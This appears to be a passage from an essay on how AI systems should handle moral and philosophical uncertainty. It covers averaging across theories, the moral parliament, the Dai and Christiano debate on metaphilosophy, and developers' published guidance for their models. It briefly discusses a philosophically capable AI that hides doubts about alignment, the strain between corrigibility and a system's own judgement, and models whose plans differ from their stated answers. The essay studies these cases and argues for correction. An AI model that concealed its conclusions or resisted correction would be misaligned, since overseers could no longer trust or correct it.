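The system should pay to stun the crabs, even though it thinks the money is probably wasted. If it acted only on the more probable theory, it would boil them alive. Averaging across the theories seems better here, for the same reason people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

With this method, a system can also ignore disputes that don't affect its decision. For example, it can schedule hospital beds without deciding whether patients have temporal parts, if the answer doesn't change the value of any option.

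But the numbers come from different theories, which may not share a unit. If we multiply every value in the "crabs matter" column by some positive number *k*, that theory still ranks the two plans in the same order. Boiling now has an expected value of −3k and stunning −0.3k − 0.7, so stunning has the higher expected value only if *k* is above about 0.26, and neither theory includes a value for *k*.

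In this example, we could set *k* to 1 by assuming that a dollar matters equally on both theories. We could instead rescale each theory so that its best and worst options are the same distance apart. The gap between the plans is 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and rescaling makes the gaps equal. The plant then follows the more probable theory and doesn't stun the crabs. Whenever two theories rank two options differently, rescaling favors the more probable theory regardless of the stakes, which averaging was supposed to take into account.

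Theories with huge stakes can also dominate the decision even at low credence. If the system gave just 1% credence to a theory on which boiling a crate of crabs alive is worth −10,000, that theory alone would contribute −100 and outweigh everything else in the table. Programmers could cap the stakes, but any cap would be another contested choice.

Some theories don't supply suitable numbers. A Kantian who thinks torture is forbidden whatever the benefits can't assign it a finite negative value, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. If they assign it minus infinity, the slightest credence in their theory settles every decision that involves torture. Non-cognitivism is even harder to include, because it is a view about what moral sentences mean and doesn't rank acts. Some philosophers would leave it out because they think nothing is at stake if there are no moral truths, but non-cognitivists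 can object that they care about torture as much as anyone does.

### The moral parliament

In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a method he had been working on with Toby Ord that doesn't need a common unit. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates debate, make deals and vote, and the agent does whatever the majority chooses.

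With ordinary voting, the delegates for a theory with 70 of the 100 seats would win every vote and never need to make a deal. Bostrom therefore suggested that all the delegates bargain as if each vote were a lottery in which an option with 30% of the votes had a 30% chance of winning.

Suppose the seafood plant also has to decide whether to spend a surplus on a clinic for its workers or on research into the nervous systems of crabs. The gains and losses for each group of delegates are:

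| Decision | Crabs matter (30 seats) | Only humans matter (70 seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stun the crabs | +9 | −1 |
| Fund the clinic instead of the research | −1 | +9 |

Without a deal, the crab delegates expect 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 and the others expect 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 1 = 6. If they agree to stun the crabs and fund the clinic, each group gets 8. Both groups prefer the deal, and neither has to compare its units with the other's. Multiplying all the crab delegates' numbers by 100 would not change their choice.

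However, the deal was possible only because the plant had a second decision to make. If stunning were the only item on the agenda, the crab delegates would have nothing to offer and the majority would vote to save the money. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore influence what happens to the crabs. A real system would also need to choose among several theories of how imaginary delegates bargain.

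Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. Their paper is about *debunking arguments*, which challenge a belief by explaining where it came from. They give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill caused this belief. The belief may still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, the cause is natural selection, which favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

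Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the wish to see wrongdoers punished or our greater concern for our own species, while others target all of morality. Dale and Saad call their status extremely controversial, but point out that even an unsound argument can affect how confident we should be in a moral view.

A parliament can represent a loss of confidence in a view by giving it fewer seats. Suppose the view that only humans matter has 70 seats. Somebody then argues that evolution would have made us favour our own species whether or not this was justified. If the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would reduce the view to 40 seats if it were, the view should now have 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 seats. A fixed axiom about which animals matter can't be partly withdrawn in this way.

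A parliament handles arguments against all of morality less well. If an argument weakens every view equally, each view keeps the same share of the seats, and the parliament's decisions don't change. Programmers also can't avoid the problem by telling a system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. As Dale and Saad observe, choosing that instruction relies on a value judgement too, and so does choosing the parliament's rules. They consider arguments against all of morality the least plausible, since people may reasonably reject an argument that would overturn most of what they believe.

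Somebody also has to decide which views get seats. If three views have equal shares and a programmer splits one into three versions, each with a full share, that view's supporters go from 33% of the seats to 60%. Dividing the original share among the versions prevents this, but somebody still has to set the original shares.

Programmers could reserve some seats for views nobody has thought of yet. Those delegates couldn't say anything useful about stunning, but they would have a reason to vote against irreversible decisions.

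### Waiting for an answer

A hypothetical machine scans a patient's brain, destroying it, and runs an exact copy on a computer. A healthy patient asks an AI system whether to go ahead. If the copy is the same person, she gains a long life, worth 10. If the copy is someone else, she dies, which is worth −20. The system has a credence of 0.6 that the copy would be her.

Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Refraining leaves her as she is, which is worth 0. But if the system could learn the answer at a cost of 1, it would recommend the scan only if she would survive. Waiting for the answer is then worth

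0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5,

which is much better than either alternative.

This calculation assumes that an answer will come. No brain scan or interview will settle the question, because the copy will say that it is the patient whether or not it is. If the chance of getting an answer is *q*, and the patient refrains when none arrives, waiting is worth 6q − 1. That beats refraining only if *q* is above 1/6, or about 17%. If each year of waiting subtracts 1 and has a 2% chance of bringing an answer, the average wait is 50 years, so waiting until the answer arrives is worth 6 − 50 = −44. A sensible system would then advise against having the scan and against paying for more research.

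The answer also has to be reliable. Suppose it always arrives but is correct with probability *r*. Acting on it has an expected value of 6r − 8(1 − r) − 1 = 14r − 9, so waiting beats refraining only if *r* exceeds about 64%. But *r* is as hard to estimate as the reliability of philosophers' testimony. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that AI could become useful for philosophy, but regards the lack of verifiable answers as the biggest part of the challenge.

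One partial test would be to give an AI system only texts from before 1850 and see whether it sides with the people who believed in atoms. A good score would be encouraging. But evidence eventually settled that question, so the test wouldn't show how well the system handles questions that evidence can't settle.

Refraining can also have serious consequences. If the patient is going to die next week, refraining might be worth −15, which makes going ahead, at −2, the better choice. Keeping options open makes sense when delay does little harm and there is a reasonable chance of learning something. Otherwise, it can mean choosing the default without examining it.

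Whether an act is reversible may depend on the philosophical question in dispute. Suppose a company deletes an AI system and restores it from a backup a year later. Someone who thinks an exact copy is the same individual will say the company reversed the deletion, while someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken existence will say that one individual ended and another began. A rule against irreversible acts would permit the deletion on the first view and could forbid it on the second.

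### Whether philosophy has to come first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks people should put much more effort into *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical questions are and how to make progress on them. His argument from philosophical difficulty is that the results of building very capable AI will depend partly on questions philosophers haven't settled, such as what is valuable and how to decide under uncertainty. AI may speed up technology much more than it speeds up philosophy, and people could then have to make enormous decisions before they understand them.

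Handing the questions to AI systems doesn't obviously help, because people would have to judge whether the systems were reasoning well. Dai thinks humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. He wants a theory of how philosophical reasoning should work, so that AI can improve on human philosophy and people have reason to trust the result.

Dai also warns alignment researchers against relying on home-made *metaethics* (theories about the nature of morality and values). Cryptographers similarly warn against home-made ciphers, because an inventor's failure to break their own cipher is poor evidence that it is secure. Dai argues that if there are moral truths independent of what people think, an AI system should be able to find and follow them, and aligning it with human values is the wrong goal, but that building a system to look for such truths could be disastrous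 if there are none.

He sees the opposite danger in designs that take people's present values as given. On his account, non-cognitivism implies that people can't be wrong about their values, so they don't need help thinking about them. A researcher who never asks how people should think about their values has in effect built non-cognitivism into the design, perhaps without having heard of it.

Dai seems right that a design can favor one philosophical theory without anyone noticing, as ontologies do, but his account of the theories is too simple. Non-cognitivists such as Simon Blackburn have worked hard to explain how someone can sensibly say "I may be wrong about this", for instance because they expect better information would change their attitude. Even if moral truths exist, human values might be a fair guide to them. A design that helps people reflect and lets them change their minds would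 therefore be reasonable under several of these theories.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagrees with Dai about how urgent the problem is. He rejects the older argument that people would have to lock in answers to a wide range of philosophical questions when they build advanced AI, and so must answer those questions first. If people keep control of their AI systems, they can continue doing philosophy afterwards. He therefore treats metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems, and doesn't think worries about the first should delay work on the second.

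Christiano accepts that ignorance of philosophy will do harm. For example, people may not know how much risk of extinction to accept to develop technology sooner. He tentatively estimated that philosophical mistakes would do modest harm in total over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years as experienced by minds that may run much faster than ours.

Christiano's reply is convincing about questions that people can leave open. BFO's developers, for example, can debate temporal parts for another hundred years without much harm. But some decisions can't be undone, and whether they are mistakes may depend on questions that no experiment can settle, such as what makes a belief rational or which beings count as individuals. People can postpone many of these decisions, but the AI systems that eventually advise on them may still start from assumptions that people wouldn't accept on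 reflection.

An AI system might try to protect itself from its own ignorance by committing to do whatever the wisest version of its present self would want. To apply this commitment, it has to define "wisest", and it might choose a version with unlimited time to think but the same ontology and the same rules for forming beliefs. If it later finds a better ontology, the commitment still refers to the old one and so preserves part of the system's original ignorance.

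Programmers could try to avoid this with an indirect goal, such as "do what people would want after ideal reflection". This has the advantage of postponing the philosophical work until after the system exists, but someone still has to define ideal reflection. A person who reads every relevant book and a person who spends ten years in a monastery might both reflect well and reach different conclusions. If the programmers ask the system to work out what "ideal" means, it needs a standard for that too.

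Christiano's position also depends on people staying in control. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the difficulty that an AI system good at philosophy might conclude that it shouldn't be highly certain that aligning with humans is right, and might hide that conclusion. A *corrigible* system, one that accepts correction and shutdown, would also often have to accept "corrections" from people who understood the matter less well than it did.

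There is still a good reason to want corrigibility, because a system that has found a moral truth looks much like one that is confident in a subtle mistake. New surgeons follow the hospital's checklist even when they think they know better, partly because the hospital can't yet tell which of them are right. This argument supports correction while people lack a way to check a system's philosophy. It doesn't settle what they should do if they find one.

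In a more recent comment in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai doubts that people can reduce all the risks of AI to an acceptable level without a long pause in development, perhaps lasting several decades. Treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. In another recent comment, Dai argues for pausing immediately, partly to gain time for work on metaphilosophy and on making AI systems better at philosophy. His June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, covered whether a good future requires philosophers to converge on answers or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

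The value of a pause, like that of waiting to learn about the brain scan, depends on the chance of getting an answer, though a pause involves a whole civilisation. Critics object that "solve metaphilosophy" is such a broad goal that nobody could tell when to end the pause. Dai also wants time to deal with concentrated power, so a pause could be worthwhile even without progress in metaphilosophy.

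Other critics suspect that there is no correct way to do philosophy, only habits that people have picked up, a possibility Dai has also considered. This could make metaphilosophy more urgent rather than pointless. A sufficiently capable AI system might discover a correct method if one existed, but without one, people can't expect the system to arrive at the habits they would endorse, and have to decide which ones they want it to start with.

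### What developers tell their models

Companies that train language models have to give them some guidance before this debate ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its guidance in a document it calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status".

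Instead of training Claude to deny that it is conscious, Anthropic leaves this contested metaphysical question open. It still acts on the possibility that Claude is conscious, since it says it cares about Claude's "psychological security". However, the constitution doesn't leave everything to judgement. It includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. A fixed rule makes sense there because the main moral theories agree that such attacks are wrong, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

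An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, describes the ethics in Claude's constitution as strongly Western and liberal, with the autonomous, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Anthropic wants Claude to respect privacy and self-determination, support democratic institutions and resist concentrations of power. It also asks Claude for professional reticence on disputed political and social questions. The article also criticizes the constitution for giving Claude competing values without much help in weighing them.

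The criticism is a fair description. A model can decline to give its opinion on abortion and still assume, whenever it gives advice, that an adult's own choice matters more than the family's. But any guidance that helps a model act will favour some values over others. Publishing the document at least lets people see and dispute those values, and Anthropic has already replaced one version.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the five values in the new version: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency, and act with care. He sees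 this approach as rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

The revised Spec bears on the idea of following what people would want after ideal reflection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. The model may point out that the user could regret an angry email, for example, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It should also support human oversight, including attempts to correct it or shut it down.

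This is mostly a position on who decides, so OpenAI doesn't have to answer every contested question. It works best when the decision mainly affects the person making it. For the seafood company, a faithful assistant could mention that crabs may suffer, give the price of stunning and let the managers choose. But the crabs have no say, and "minimise harm" doesn't by itself settle whether harm to them counts. If the model defers to the managers, it acts on their view of whether it does.

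Dale and Saad make a related distinction between AI systems. Aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences may be fine if it can significantly affect only the owner, but no single person's preferences should govern a system that could shape humanity's whole future. A model that hundreds of companies use to plan their operations falls between the two.

Publishing guidance doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when faithfulness to a user conflicts with preventing harm, because every reading of the rules gives the right result.

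Training on contested questions can also change answers it didn't target, as Chua and colleagues found with claims of consciousness. Lopez-Sola and colleagues shifted some answers with a one-line instruction. But those experiments mostly measured models' answers, and an agent could behave differently. A model might write a balanced paragraph about whether crabs feel pain and then leave stunning out of every plan it drew up. To check for this, a developer would also have to ask for plans, varying the price of stunning and not mentioning that the test was about crabs.
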